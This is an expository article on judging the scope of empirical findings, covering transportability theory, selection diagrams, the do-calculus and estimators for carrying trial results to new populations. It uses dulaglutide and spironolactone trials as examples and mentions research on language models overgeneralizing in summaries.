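# Teaching and testing AI models to reason about the scope of empirical evidence

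## What the scope of a finding is

The scope of an empirical finding is the range of populations, settings, doses and times for which the evidence supports a conclusion. A study measures an effect in certain people under certain conditions, but those who use it usually want to apply the result to other people, such as a doctor's next patient or next year's pupils. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions, has a formal theory of when a result carries over, and medicine has less formal ways of judging this. Researchers have recently begun to test whether language models can judge scope too.

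A 2022 trial tested dulaglutide, an injected drug, in youths with type 2 diabetes. Its investigators concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, in youths treated with or without metformin or long-acting insulin, and that the drug had no effect on body-mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had several models summarize abstracts like the one for this trial. LLaMA 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with the disease.

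That sentence omits the doses, the 26-week period, the placebo and the result on body mass, and it adds the word "safe", though it is not plainly false. It is also a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a generic such as "children like sweets" can mean some, most or all children, so a reader cannot tell how broad the claim is.

### The limits of one trial

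A finding's scope can be limited in six ways that are worth distinguishing. *Pediatric diabetes update* (Gujral and Rapaport, 2022) gives the trial's entry criteria and locations. The investigators' conclusion was careful, but it left out several of these.

| Limit | In the trial | In the model's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 154 youths aged 10 to 17, body-mass index above the 85th percentile, glycated hemoglobin (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.5% to 11.0% | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
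| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Absent |
| Setting | 46 centers in nine countries | Absent |
| Duration | 26 weeks against placebo | Absent |
| Comparison | Placebo | Absent |
| Outcome | Change in glycated hemoglobin; also body mass and safety | Blood sugar control and safety |

The comparison with placebo shows that dulaglutide works better than an inactive injection, but a doctor may be choosing between dulaglutide and more insulin. Duration matters because glycated hemoglobin tended to rise again after the placebo-controlled period ended, which Gujral and Rapaport tentatively attribute to the underlying disease getting worse. The evidence that the drug is "safe" is limited by the size of the group, since only about 103 of the youths received dulaglutide during the first 26 weeks. If a side effect occurs in one patient in a hundred, a group of that size has about a one-in-three chance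 of including no cases.

Negative results also have a scope. Drugs in dulaglutide's class cause weight loss in adults, but Berman, Vidmar and Chao (2023), in *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, found no significant improvement in weight in the main trials among youths with diabetes. They also describe a later analysis of liraglutide, a related drug, which found a significant reduction in youths' body-mass index (BMI) at 52 weeks but not at 26. A finding of "no effect on BMI" may therefore apply only to the first six months of treatment.

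A finding's scope can, though, extend beyond the conditions in the study. Nobody expects dulaglutide to stop working in a boy at the 84th percentile of body mass, for example. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had evidence from adults as well as this trial, approved the drug in 2022 for people aged ten and older with type 2 diabetes. Peters and Chin-Yee call generalization an essential part of science where the evidence warrants it. They measured whether a summary went further than its text, not whether the broader claim was true.

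### What a trial measures, and for whom

A randomized trial assigns the treatment at random. Each participant has two potential outcomes, Y¹ with the treatment and Y⁰ without it, but researchers can observe only one of them. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in everything except the treatment, so the difference between their average results estimates the average treatment effect, E(Y¹ − Y⁰), where E is the average over a population.

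The dulaglutide trial shows why the comparison group is needed. Glycated hemoglobin fell by 0.8 percentage points in the youths on the drug and rose by 0.6 in those on placebo. The estimated effect is −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −1.9 to −0.8. Anyone who looked only at the treated youths would have estimated a benefit little more than half as large.

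An average is always taken over some group of people. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) defines validity relative to such groups. A study has internal validity if its estimate is unbiased for the study population, the people whom the sample represents. It has external validity if the estimate is also unbiased for another population, such as the target population for a decision. Randomization protects only internal validity. An observational study, in which researchers record what doctors and patients chose, may have a more representative sample but a less trustworthy comparison. Degtiar and Rose note that the bias from an unrepresentative trial can exceed the bias from the lack of randomization in an observational study, so knowing that a trial was randomized is not enough to decide whether to rely on it for a given patient.

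Problems of external validity fall into two kinds, depending on how the study population relates to the target population. Generalizability concerns a study population that is part of the target, as when a health service applies a trial's result to all the patients the trial recruited from. If the study population is at least partly outside the target, the problem is one of transportability. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case, in which a network of city hospitals measures the effect of a new respiratory therapy and the result is needed for a rural region with a different age distribution and different air quality.

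A difference in age between a study population and a target population changes a treatment's average effect only if age is an effect modifier, a characteristic on which the size of the effect depends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dulaglutide lowers glycated hemoglobin by 1.6 points in youths who take no insulin and by 0.8 points in youths who do. If three quarters of the study population take no insulin, the average effect in the study is 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.4 points. In a clinic where only a quarter take no insulin, the average effect is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.0 point, even though the drug acts the same way on each kind of patient. If the drug worked equally well in both kinds of patient, the clinic's different mix would not change the average. A long list of differences between a study and a target is therefore weak evidence that the result fails to carry over. To judge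 that, one needs to know whether any of the differences modifies the effect.

Differences between patients are only one source of mismatch. Degtiar and Rose add differences in setting, in how the treatment is delivered (timing, dosage, staff training), and in how and when researchers measure the outcome. Most of the statistical methods they review correct for differences between patients and assume that everything else is the same.

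### Observing a treatment and setting it

Saying which differences matter requires a way to write down what affects what. A causal diagram does this with arrows. In heart failure, for example, the severity of the illness affects whether a doctor prescribes the drug spironolactone, and both severity and the drug affect the risk of death, so the diagram has three variables and three arrows. A missing arrow is also a claim, often a strong one, that one variable has no direct effect on another.

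P(death | spironolactone) is the proportion who die among patients observed taking the drug, whereas P(death | do(spironolactone)) is the proportion who would die if every patient in the population were given it. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines the do operation as deleting the rule in the model that normally determines the treatment, setting the treatment to a fixed value and leaving all the other rules alone. On the diagram, this erases the arrow from severity to the drug. A randomized trial does something similar in real life, because random assignment replaces the doctor's judgment.

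In the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), a trial in severe heart failure, spironolactone cut the risk of death by about 30%. In *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission*, other researchers tried to reproduce this result from ordinary medical records by pairing treated patients with similar untreated ones. Survival among the treated patients closely matched that in the trial, at just over 80% after a year, but they appeared to die substantially more often than their untreated partners. This is probably because doctors gave the drug to patients who were sicker in ways the records did not fully capture.

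Setting the treatment rather than observing it solves that problem but doesn't settle the finding's scope. P(death | do(spironolactone)) in the trial's population may still differ from the same quantity in a district hospital. The events after RALES show how much this difference can matter.

### Two ways to misjudge scope

Spironolactone makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalemia) can stop the heart. ACE inhibitors, which most heart-failure patients also take, increase the risk. According to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* (Villacorta Junior and Villacorta, 2017), the RALES investigators guarded against this by excluding patients with poor kidney function or high potassium and by testing participants' blood monthly for three months, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that. Severe hyperkalemia occurred in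 2% of patients on the drug and 1% on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Doctors took up the result quickly and, it seems, without all of its conditions. This is overgeneralization, or drawing a conclusion broader than the evidence supports. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, tracked prescriptions and hospital admissions among more than 1.3 million people aged 66 and over in Ontario. Among those on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure, spironolactone prescriptions rose from 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 by late 2001. Admissions for hyperkalemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000. For 2001 alone, the researchers estimated 560 more such admissions than expected and 73 more deaths in hospital (95% confidence interval 27 to 120),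 with no significant fall in deaths overall. Villacorta Junior and Villacorta report that in the United States, prescriptions increased sevenfold and 31% of the patients who received the drug fell outside the trial's criteria.

Data from Scotland suggest that the trial's result can apply to ordinary patients. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, by Wei, Struthers and colleagues, covers the same years in Tayside, a region of about 400,000 people. Among comparable heart-failure patients, use of the drug rose from 19.8 to 70.1 per 100, well above Ontario's level, but admissions for hyperkalemia stayed rare, with two in the last quarter of 2001. Over the same period, the number of potassium tests in patients on spironolactone doubled. In the University of Dundee's *Study offers reassurance on commonly prescribed drug* (2010), the team's senior author credited low doses and careful blood monitoring.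 The study covers one region and did not adjust for other risk factors, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the limit that mattered most in Ontario was the setting, since the benefit held where patients had their blood checked.

The Ontario finding then had its own scope problem. Villacorta Junior and Villacorta, two Brazilian cardiologists, complain that many now cite it to justify their fear of the drug, and that excessive caution leaves heart-failure patients without effective treatment. This is undergeneralization, which means refusing to extend a finding, or narrowing it, when the evidence supports the broader conclusion.

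The starkest cases involve pregnancy, because trials have so often excluded pregnant women. *Preventing Maternal Deaths* reviews the United Kingdom's official enquiries into maternal deaths and describes women who had clear warning signs of stroke, were not given a brain MRI because they were pregnant, and died of stroke. Others with cancer waited for scans, or for chemotherapy that doctors delayed until after the birth even though it was safe to give. Enquiries into deaths cannot show how often such caution was right, but they do show that it can be fatal. Early COVID-19 vaccine trials also excluded pregnant participants. Brown University School of Public Health's *Excluding pregnant and nursing people from clinical trials causes more harm* (2025) reports that including them could have prevented roughly 8% of all maternal deaths in the United States between March and November 2021. This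 estimate assumes that pregnant women would then have accepted the vaccine as readily as other women of the same age and state.

Still, researchers had a reason to exclude pregnant people from trials. Thalidomide, a drug from the late 1950s, caused about 8,000 birth defects, and no amount of evidence from people who were not pregnant would have revealed the danger. Pregnancy changes the effects of some treatments but not others, so a rule that findings always apply to pregnant people, or that they never do, will be wrong for some treatments.

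Type 2 diabetes in young people is a milder case of the same difficulty. Until 2019 American regulators had approved only metformin and insulin for these patients, and in one large study metformin alone failed after a median of 11.5 months. Berman and colleagues ask doctors to consider the harm to adolescents who cannot benefit from newer drugs while long trials continue. A doctor who assumed that dulaglutide would work in adolescents as it does in adults would have been right about blood sugar but wrong about weight, at least over 26 weeks.

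Undergeneralization attracts less blame than overgeneralization. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that the literature on external validity consists mainly of "threats", explanations of what might go wrong, and seldom includes the assumptions that would justify applying a result elsewhere. They argue that citing a threat makes a researcher look prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites attack. But any decision about the next patient, including a decision to withhold a drug, depends on some such assumption, even if nobody states it.

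### Why ask this of language models

Researchers, students and journalists increasingly use chatbots to read about science, and Peters and Chin-Yee note the growing use of chatbots in medical education and clinical practice to summarize research and answer medical questions. Models now also help plan experiments. If a summary leaves out the dose a study tested, someone who reads only the summary can't tell what it was. When a 78-year-old woman with weak kidneys asks a chatbot about spironolactone, she is in effect asking whether a trial result from patients with an average age of 65 applies to her, even if she has never heard of the trial. A scientist who asks which experiment to run next needs to know which people and doses the existing results already cover.

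Attaching the warning "results may not apply to everyone" to every answer would help none of them. The woman needs to know that her kidneys matter and that regular blood tests change the risk. To give such an answer, a model has to work out which differences between the study and the case at hand change the effect. Selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams that mark where two populations differ, make this a problem with a definite solution.

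## Deciding from a diagram whether an effect carries over

A selection diagram starts from an ordinary causal diagram that the study population and the target population share. In this diagram, a rule determines each variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that the diagram leaves out. For each variable, the analyst considers whether the rule or the mix of background factors might differ between the two populations. If either might, she adds a square node labeled S with an arrow into that variable.

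Suppose a district hospital wants to use the results of RALES to estimate how often spironolactone would cause hyperkalemia in its own patients. A diagram of the problem has four variables: kidney function, the schedule of blood tests, the drug and hyperkalemia. Arrows run from the first three to hyperkalemia, and another runs from kidney function to the drug because doctors check the kidneys before prescribing. The hospital's patients have weaker kidneys than the trial's, so an S node points at kidney function. The hospital also tests blood less often and its doctors have their own prescribing habits, so S nodes point at the schedule and the drug too. Omitting an S node from hyperkalemia means making a biological assumption that patients with the same kidney function, tests and treatment run the same risk in either population.

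*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that an ordinary arrow allows for an influence without asserting one. S nodes follow the same logic. Adding an S node allows for the possibility that a mechanism differs between two populations, while omitting it assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. Pearl and Bareinboim describe the extreme case, in which S nodes point at every variable. The analyst is then unwilling to assume that the populations share any mechanism, so the trial provides no information about the target population.

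One S node can also point to several variables. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) deals with populations in which treating one person affects others, as with vaccination. If two populations differ in who has contact with whom, that single difference changes both the characteristics of a person's neighbors and how many of them were treated, so the S node for the network has arrows into all of these variables.

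### What it takes for an effect to be transportable

P denotes probabilities in the study population, and P* denotes probabilities in the target. Researchers want to know P*(y | do(x)), the probability of outcome y if everyone in the target received treatment x. They have a trial and ordinary records from the study population, but only ordinary records from the target. Pearl and Bareinboim call the effect transportable if all models that fit both the selection diagram and these data give the same value of P*(y | do(x)). A transportable effect can still differ between the two populations, and could be twice as large in the target.

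The analyst traces the paths from the S nodes to the outcome to see whether a difference between the populations can reach it. On the path S → age → outcome, a difference in age makes the outcomes differ, but comparing only people of the same age blocks the path. Holding a common cause fixed also blocks a path. But if two arrows on a path meet at a variable, that variable blocks the path unless it is held fixed. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but someone who knows that at least one came up tails can infer from seeing one head that the other is tails.

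A set of variables Z is *s-admissible* if holding Z and the treatment X fixed blocks every path from the S nodes to the outcome Y, once the analyst has removed all arrows into X, as random assignment does. If Z is s-admissible, then

P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z)

In words, people who are alike on Z respond alike, on average, in both populations.

In the hospital's diagram, kidney function and the testing schedule together form an s-admissible set. The S node on the drug doesn't matter, because the check for s-admissibility removes all arrows into the treatment, including that node's only arrow. A difference in how readily doctors prescribe, like the one between Ontario and Tayside, alone is therefore no reason to expect a different effect in the whole population of patients. But RALES tested every participant on the same schedule, so its data can't be used to estimate the risk under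 a laxer one, even though the diagram permits the calculation.

### Three diagrams and their answers

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the theory with a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York. In every version of the example, the two cities differ in a measured variable Z, but Z's place in the diagram varies.

| Z | Arrows | S points at |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Age → treatment, age → outcome, treatment → outcome | Age |
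| Language skill | The same arrows for age, which nobody measured, plus age → language skill | Language skill |
| A biomarker, such as cholesterol | Treatment → biomarker → outcome, treatment → outcome | The biomarker |

All three diagrams also allow for hidden common causes of treatment and outcome, so ordinary records from New York would not be enough to estimate the effect there.

**Age.** Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by 2 percentage points in young patients and by 10 points in old ones. The trial was 80% young, so its average effect was 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points. The target is only 30% young. The laws of probability allow the analyst to split the unknown quantity by age:

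P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

where Σz means a sum over all values of z, here the age groups. Two facts from the diagram simplify this. Age is s-admissible, because the only open path from S to the outcome runs through it, so the star on the first factor can go. Treatment cannot change anyone's age, so P*(z | do(x)) is simply P*(z). The result is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

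An expression like this, which combines study results with target data, is called a transport formula. Here the age-specific results come from the trial and the age distribution comes from the target. Applying the formula to the drug and to placebo, then subtracting, gives an average effect in the target of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 points, more than double the trial's 3.6. Knowing only that the trial's patients were younger would give a reader reason to doubt the 3.6 but no way to calculate the 7.6.

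Demographers have reweighted results like this for about a century and call it standardization. Pearl and Bareinboim add the condition that makes it valid, which here is that no S node points to the outcome. If old people in New York are frailer than old people in Los Angeles, and frailty changes the drug's effect, the condition fails and 7.6 is the wrong number. When the condition holds, researchers usually apply the formula by weighting each trial participant.

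**A proxy for age.** Suppose nobody recorded age, and researchers have only the results of a language test. The score depends on age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. In the trial, all the old patients and a quarter of the young ones score high, so 40% of participants are high scorers. Half of these are old, so the drug's average effect among them is 6 points. The low scorers are all young, so the average effect among them is 2 points.

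In the target, 77.5% of people score high. Reweighting by test score, as if it were age, gives 0.775 × 6 + 0.225 × 2 = 5.1 points. But suppose that the two cities have the same mix of ages, and that New Yorkers simply acquire the skill earlier in life. Then the true effect in New York is still 3.6 points, and the reweighting has introduced an error of 1.5. High scorers in New York are younger than high scorers in Los Angeles, so the trial's figure of 6 points no longer describes them. The correct formula leaves the trial's result alone:

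P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

In the diagram, the path from S to the outcome is S → language skill ← age → outcome, with two arrows meeting at language skill. The path is blocked as long as we don't adjust for language skill, so the empty set is s-admissible. Adjusting for language skill opens the path and introduces the difference that the adjustment was supposed to remove. The common advice to adjust for everything that differs between a trial and a target is therefore unsafe.

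The answer depends on where the difference in scores comes from. If New York had the same link between age and skill as Los Angeles but only 30% of its population were young, it would also have 77.5% high scorers. The true effect would then be 7.6 points, and the reweighted figure of 5.1 would again be wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that if age is unmeasured, we can't tell which situation holds from data on treatment, skill and outcome. They conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one, since two problems with the same data can have different right answers.

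Drug developers often look for a surrogate endpoint, a quantity such as cholesterol that the treatment changes and that predicts the outcome patients care about. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that after a trial shows cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell other products that lower it, and a few years later people's cholesterol responds differently to the original drug. The study population and the target population can therefore be the same city at two different times.

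Suppose that, among people on the drug, 5% of those with low cholesterol have a heart attack and 15% of those with high cholesterol do. In the trial, 80% of treated patients reached a low level, so their overall risk was 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7%. In the target only half of them do. Cholesterol is s-admissible here, so the risk at each level carries over. But the treatment affects cholesterol, which means that the analyst can't replace P*(z | do(x)) with the plain distribution P*(z). She can replace it with P*(z | x), the distribution among people in the target who take the drug, because in this diagram nothing else connects taking the drug with cholesterol. The formula is

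P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

and the risk on the drug in the target is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10%. Using the formula for age instead would give a different answer. If only a tenth of the target's people take the drug, and a fifth of the rest have low cholesterol, then 23% of the whole population have low cholesterol and the calculation gives 12.7%.

The weights now depend on the treatment, so the analyst has to calculate the risk with and without the drug separately and then subtract, rather than just reweight the differences as for age. The formula would also fail if, for example, health-conscious people were more likely both to take the drug and to eat well. In that case the records can't supply the weights, but a second trial in the target could, and it would need to measure only cholesterol.

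### A procedure for every diagram

Each of these derivations used a fact about the diagram to rewrite a probability. The do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, reduces such rewriting to three rules, each with a condition that the analyst can check on the diagram. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) summarizes them. The first rule lets the analyst drop an observation that adds no information about the outcome. The second lets the analyst replace do(x) with an ordinary observation of x when x is connected to the outcome only through its effects. The third lets the analyst drop an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

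In most causal problems, the aim is to get rid of do(x) altogether so that ordinary records are enough. Transport has a different aim. The analyst writes the target quantity as P(y | do(x), s*), where s* means that the S nodes are set to the target population, and tries to reach an expression in which no factor contains both do(x) and s*. A factor with do(x) alone can come from the trial, and a factor with s* alone can come from the target's records. For age, splitting the quantity by z gives

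Σz P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

The first rule removes s* from the first factor, and the third rule removes do(x) from the second factor. For the biomarker, the first step is the same, and then the second rule turns do(x) into x.

Someone who applies the rules by hand and fails to derive a formula can't tell whether the effect is untransportable or she missed a step. Pearl and Bareinboim's step-by-step procedure handles many diagrams but misses some transportable effects. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) closes this gap with an algorithm that divides the diagram into clusters of variables that share hidden causes and breaks the target quantity into one factor for each cluster. The algorithm tries to obtain each factor from the trial or from the target's own records. If every factor has a source, it multiplies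 the factors and returns the transport formula. Otherwise, it returns the part of the diagram responsible for the failure.

Every formula the algorithm returns is provably correct, and whenever it stops without one, provably no formula exists. The three rules of the do-calculus are also provably enough to derive every transport formula. For any selection diagram, then, whether an effect carries over has a definite answer, which a computer can find before anyone has collected data. Such diagrams therefore make good test items for language models.

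Having the formula early helps with planning. For one larger diagram, with variables T, W and Z between or around treatment and outcome, the formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) Σw P*(z | w) Σt P(w | do(x), t) P*(t)

The formula shows which data are needed from the trial and the target. The trial has to measure how the outcome depends on treatment at each level of Z, and how W depends on treatment at each level of T. The target's records have to supply only the distribution of T and the relation between W and Z. The diagram also contains U and V, but nobody needs to measure them in either place.

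### When no formula exists

The smallest diagram without a transport formula has a treatment, an outcome and a hidden trait that affects both, with an S node on the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that no formula exists by constructing two models that match on everything researchers could observe but give different effects in the target population.

Half of the people in each population have the hidden trait, and exactly those who have it choose to take the drug. In the study population, people recover if they have the drug or the trait but not both. The records there show no recoveries at all, since everyone has both or neither. A trial, which assigns the drug regardless of the trait, finds that 50% recover in each group. In the target, the records show that everybody recovers. These records cover people with both the drug and the trait and people with neither. Nobody has seen what happens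 in the target to someone with only one of them, and the trial can't fill the gap, because the S node means that recovery may follow a different rule there. Four possibilities fit all the data:

| Drug without trait | Trait without drug | Recovery if all take the drug | Recovery if none do | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | No recovery | 50% | 50% | None |
| Recovery | Recovery | 100% | 100% | None |
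| Recovery | No recovery | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| No recovery | Recovery | 50% | 100% | −50 points |

The top two rows are Bareinboim and Pearl's models. They show that the data do not determine the recovery rate under treatment, which could be 50% or 100%. The drug makes no difference in either model. The other two rows follow the same pattern and show that the data do not determine the drug's effect either, since it might help, harm or do nothing.

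"Not transportable" therefore means that the assumptions and the data can't determine the drug's effect in the target. It isn't evidence that the drug fails to work there, or even that it works differently. In this example, the trial found no effect, and the drug also has no effect in two of the four possible targets.

The problem is unsolvable only when the hidden trait and the S node pointing at the outcome are both present. Without the hidden trait, the target's records alone would be enough to identify the effect, however much the two populations differed in how people recover, and the trial's result would carry over unchanged if no S node pointed at the outcome. The same combination can also block transport further up the diagram. If the treatment works through an intermediate variable, a hidden common cause of the treatment and that variable, together with an S node on that variable,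 is enough to block transport even though no S node points at the outcome.

Pearl and Bareinboim describe their theorems as a worst-case analysis, because the theorems allow every variable to modify the effect of every other. A researcher who assumes more, for example that the effects of two causes add up, can sometimes transport an effect when doing so could not be justified from the diagram alone. Combining trials from several populations may also settle a question that no single trial could.

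It may be possible to narrow the answer down even without new assumptions or data. In the story above, half of the target's people took the drug and recovered, so between 50% and 100% would recover if everyone took it. The same reasoning gives the same range without the drug, so the effect must lie between −50 and +50 percentage points. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls a probability partially transportable when the available data confine it to a range narrower than 0 to 1, and presents an algorithm that derives such bounds from a selection diagram. The bounds in this example are too wide to help a doctor much, but they rule out the possibility that most patients would fail to recover on the drug.

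### What to do when nobody knows the diagram

All of this assumes that researchers know the selection diagram, which they rarely do in practice. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that placing the S nodes takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. They argue that any careful observational study requires similar knowledge, and that writing the assumptions down lets other people dispute them. In the hospital's case, a kidney specialist could object that the patients' other drugs also affect potassium, and that an S node is missing.

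This reply is good in principle, because applying a trial without a diagram also rests on such assumptions, but it is less helpful in practice. An explicit assumption can still be false, and the language test shows that data sometimes can't expose the mistake. Two specialists who disagree about a single S node may get different formulas, and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

A different approach is to look for s-admissible sets in the data. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, combine a trial in one population with ordinary records from another. They search for a set of patient characteristics that is s-admissible and also removes the confounding in the target's records. If a set does both, then among patients who are alike on it, the trial and the records should show the same outcomes under the same treatment:

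P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z)

Both sides of this equation can be measured. The method starts by giving each candidate set even odds of being valid, then updates those odds according to how well the target's records predict the trial's results. It builds the set by adding or removing one characteristic at a time. If the best set still seems too unlikely to be valid, the method returns no estimate.

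Lelova and colleagues assume that the error from moving between populations never exactly cancels the error from confounding. If it did, the two sides would match even though the set failed on both counts. Their method also needs records of patients in the target population who have already received the treatment, which rules out new drugs. It can be too cautious as well, because if the records suffer from hidden confounding, it returns nothing even when the trial's results would have carried over. It would probably have returned nothing for the heart-failure records in which sicker patients seem to have received spironolactone.

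In simulations, the method did better than estimates that adjusted for every available variable when one of those variables should have been left out, as in the language example. It did worse at detecting problems that affected a smaller share of people. Lelova and colleagues took a marketing experiment on about 64,000 customers, kept a fifth of it as the trial and added artificial errors to the rest, so that no set of characteristics was valid. When the errors affected 29% of customers, the method correctly rejected the full set in all 20 runs, even with only 50 people in the trial. When they affected 15%, it rejected the full set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 people and only 10 of 20 with 1,000. A rival test, set to a strict tolerance, detected the problem in every run with 300 or more people. One worry when applying a trial's result is that a minority of patients will respond differently. This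 method can miss such a minority, so a favorable result from it is not strong evidence that the trial's result applies to everyone.

It also can't recover the selection diagram itself. Lelova and colleagues note that data do not identify where the S nodes belong. Their method avoids this problem by finding one usable set of characteristics instead of a full account of how the populations differ.

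Felekis and colleagues address cases where the diagram is known but yields no formula, or where there are no data from the target. They use causal abstraction, a theory of how one causal model can stand in for another. They look for one mapping that turns the study population's results under every intervention into the target's, rather than a formula for a single effect. When no exact mapping exists, they take the best approximate one and use its worst-case error to put an interval around the transported result. The user must set a limit in advance on how far the target's mechanisms may have shifted, and the interval is guaranteed only if the real shift stays within that limit.

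One of their tests used simulated data and the small diagram that has no transport formula. The true average outcome under treatment in the target was 1.80. When they supplied the direction and size of the shift, which they knew because they had built the simulation, the sharper of the method's two intervals contained the true value but was 3.20 wide. With the same allowance for error but no information about direction, the sharper interval ended at 1.72, below the true value. They also tried the method on data about tree cover and dissolved oxygen in the streams of Portland, Oregon. When they chose the allowance by how well the mapped data fitted the target's records, it was so small that the sharper interval excluded the reference value at every level of tree cover they examined. The interval contained the reference value at every level only when the allowance was ten times larger.

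Such an interval is more useful than a bare "not transportable" to someone who has to decide anyway. But the method works only for linear models, and it doesn't help a researcher draw the selection diagram. She must already have the causal diagram and a list of the mechanisms that may have shifted.

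## Estimating a trial's effect in a different population

A transport formula shows what to calculate, but it is written as if every probability in it were known. A real trial has a few hundred or a few thousand participants who differ in many ways besides age, so some combinations of characteristics occur in only a handful of people. Statisticians and epidemiologists have methods for estimating a target population's average effect from such data. They usually start from a list of measured characteristics, or covariates, rather than a diagram.

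Martin, Díaz and Santacatterina (2026), in *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects*, trace this work back to Cole and Stuart, who in 2010 reweighted an HIV trial to resemble a national population. In 2011, Stuart and colleagues used similar calculations to assess how well a trial represents its target population. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, set out the general approach. The analyst has covariates, treatments and outcomes for the trial's participants, but only covariates for people in the target population. This is usual for a new drug, because nobody outside the trials has taken it yet.

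### Four assumptions

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A valid trial | Chance decided who received which treatment, and every participant could have received either |
| Exchangeability between trial and target | People with the same covariates would do equally well, on average, in the trial and in the target if they received the same treatment |
| Overlap | Every kind of person in the target had some chance of being in the trial |
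| The same treatment | The treatment is the same in both places, and taking part in a trial does not itself change the outcome |

If Yᵃ is the potential outcome under treatment a, and X stands for the covariates, exchangeability between trial and target means that

E(Yᵃ | X, trial) = E(Yᵃ | X, target)

The first two assumptions have counterparts in a selection diagram. A valid trial corresponds to removing the arrows into the treatment, and exchangeability follows if the covariates form an s-admissible set. The equation is slightly weaker than s-admissibility because it only requires the averages to match.

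A diagram is therefore one way to argue for the equation. An analyst without one has to defend the list of covariates directly and may be tempted to include every measured variable, which is how the adjustment for language skill went wrong. Dahabreh and colleagues call exchangeability between trial and target a strong assumption that these data cannot test.

The assumption about treatment is also easy to overlook. In *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat trial participation as a package of actions that can include regular contact with researchers and help with taking the drug. For simplicity, they assume that this package affects the outcome only through the treatment. That assumption would have been doubtful in RALES, where participants had frequent blood tests.

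### Three estimators

Suppose the heart-attack trial from the age example had 1,000 participants, half of them on the drug, with these results:

| Participants | Heart attacks on the drug | Heart attacks on placebo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 young | 16 of 400 (4%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 2 points |
| 200 old | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 points |
| All | 36 of 500 (7.2%) | 54 of 500 (10.8%) | 3.6 points |

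The analyst also has records of 1,000 people from the target, of whom 300 are young and 700 are old.

**Weighting.** The analyst pools the two groups and works out, for each kind of person, the odds of being in the target rather than the trial:

w(X) = P(target | X) / P(trial | X)

There are 300 young people from the target and 800 from the trial, so each young participant gets a weight of 300/800 = 0.375. Each old participant gets 700/200 = 3.5. The estimated risk under treatment a is a weighted average over the participants who received it:

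Σ w(Xᵢ) Yᵢ / Σ w(Xᵢ)

This gives a risk on the drug of (0.375 × 16 + 3.5 × 20) / (0.375 × 400 + 3.5 × 100) = 76/500, or 15.2%. The same calculation gives 22.8% on placebo, so the drug reduces the risk by 7.6 percentage points in the target population, which matches the result from the transport formula. The analyst can find the odds by counting when there are only two age groups, but with ten covariates she needs a statistical model of who takes part, and the weights will be wrong if that model is wrong. If the chance of receiving the drug differed between participants, she would also divide each person's weight by their probability of receiving the treatment they got.

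**Modeling the outcome.** Another approach is to use the trial to build a model, gₐ(X), that predicts a person's outcome under treatment a. The analyst applies it to each of the m people in the target's records and averages the predictions:

(1/m) Σ gₐ(Xⱼ)

Here the model predicts a 4% risk on the drug for each young person and 20% for each old one, so the average risk in the target population is (300 × 4 + 700 × 20)/1,000 = 15.2%. The placebo figure is again 22.8%. This method doesn't require a model of who joins trials, but the predictions have to be right for the kinds of people who are common in the target population, and the trial may have the least data on those people.

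**Combining the two.** A doubly robust estimator starts with the model's average prediction for the target and then corrects it by the model's weighted average error in the trial:

(1/m) Σ gₐ(Xⱼ) + Σ w(Xᵢ) (Yᵢ − gₐ(Xᵢ)) / Σ w(Xᵢ)

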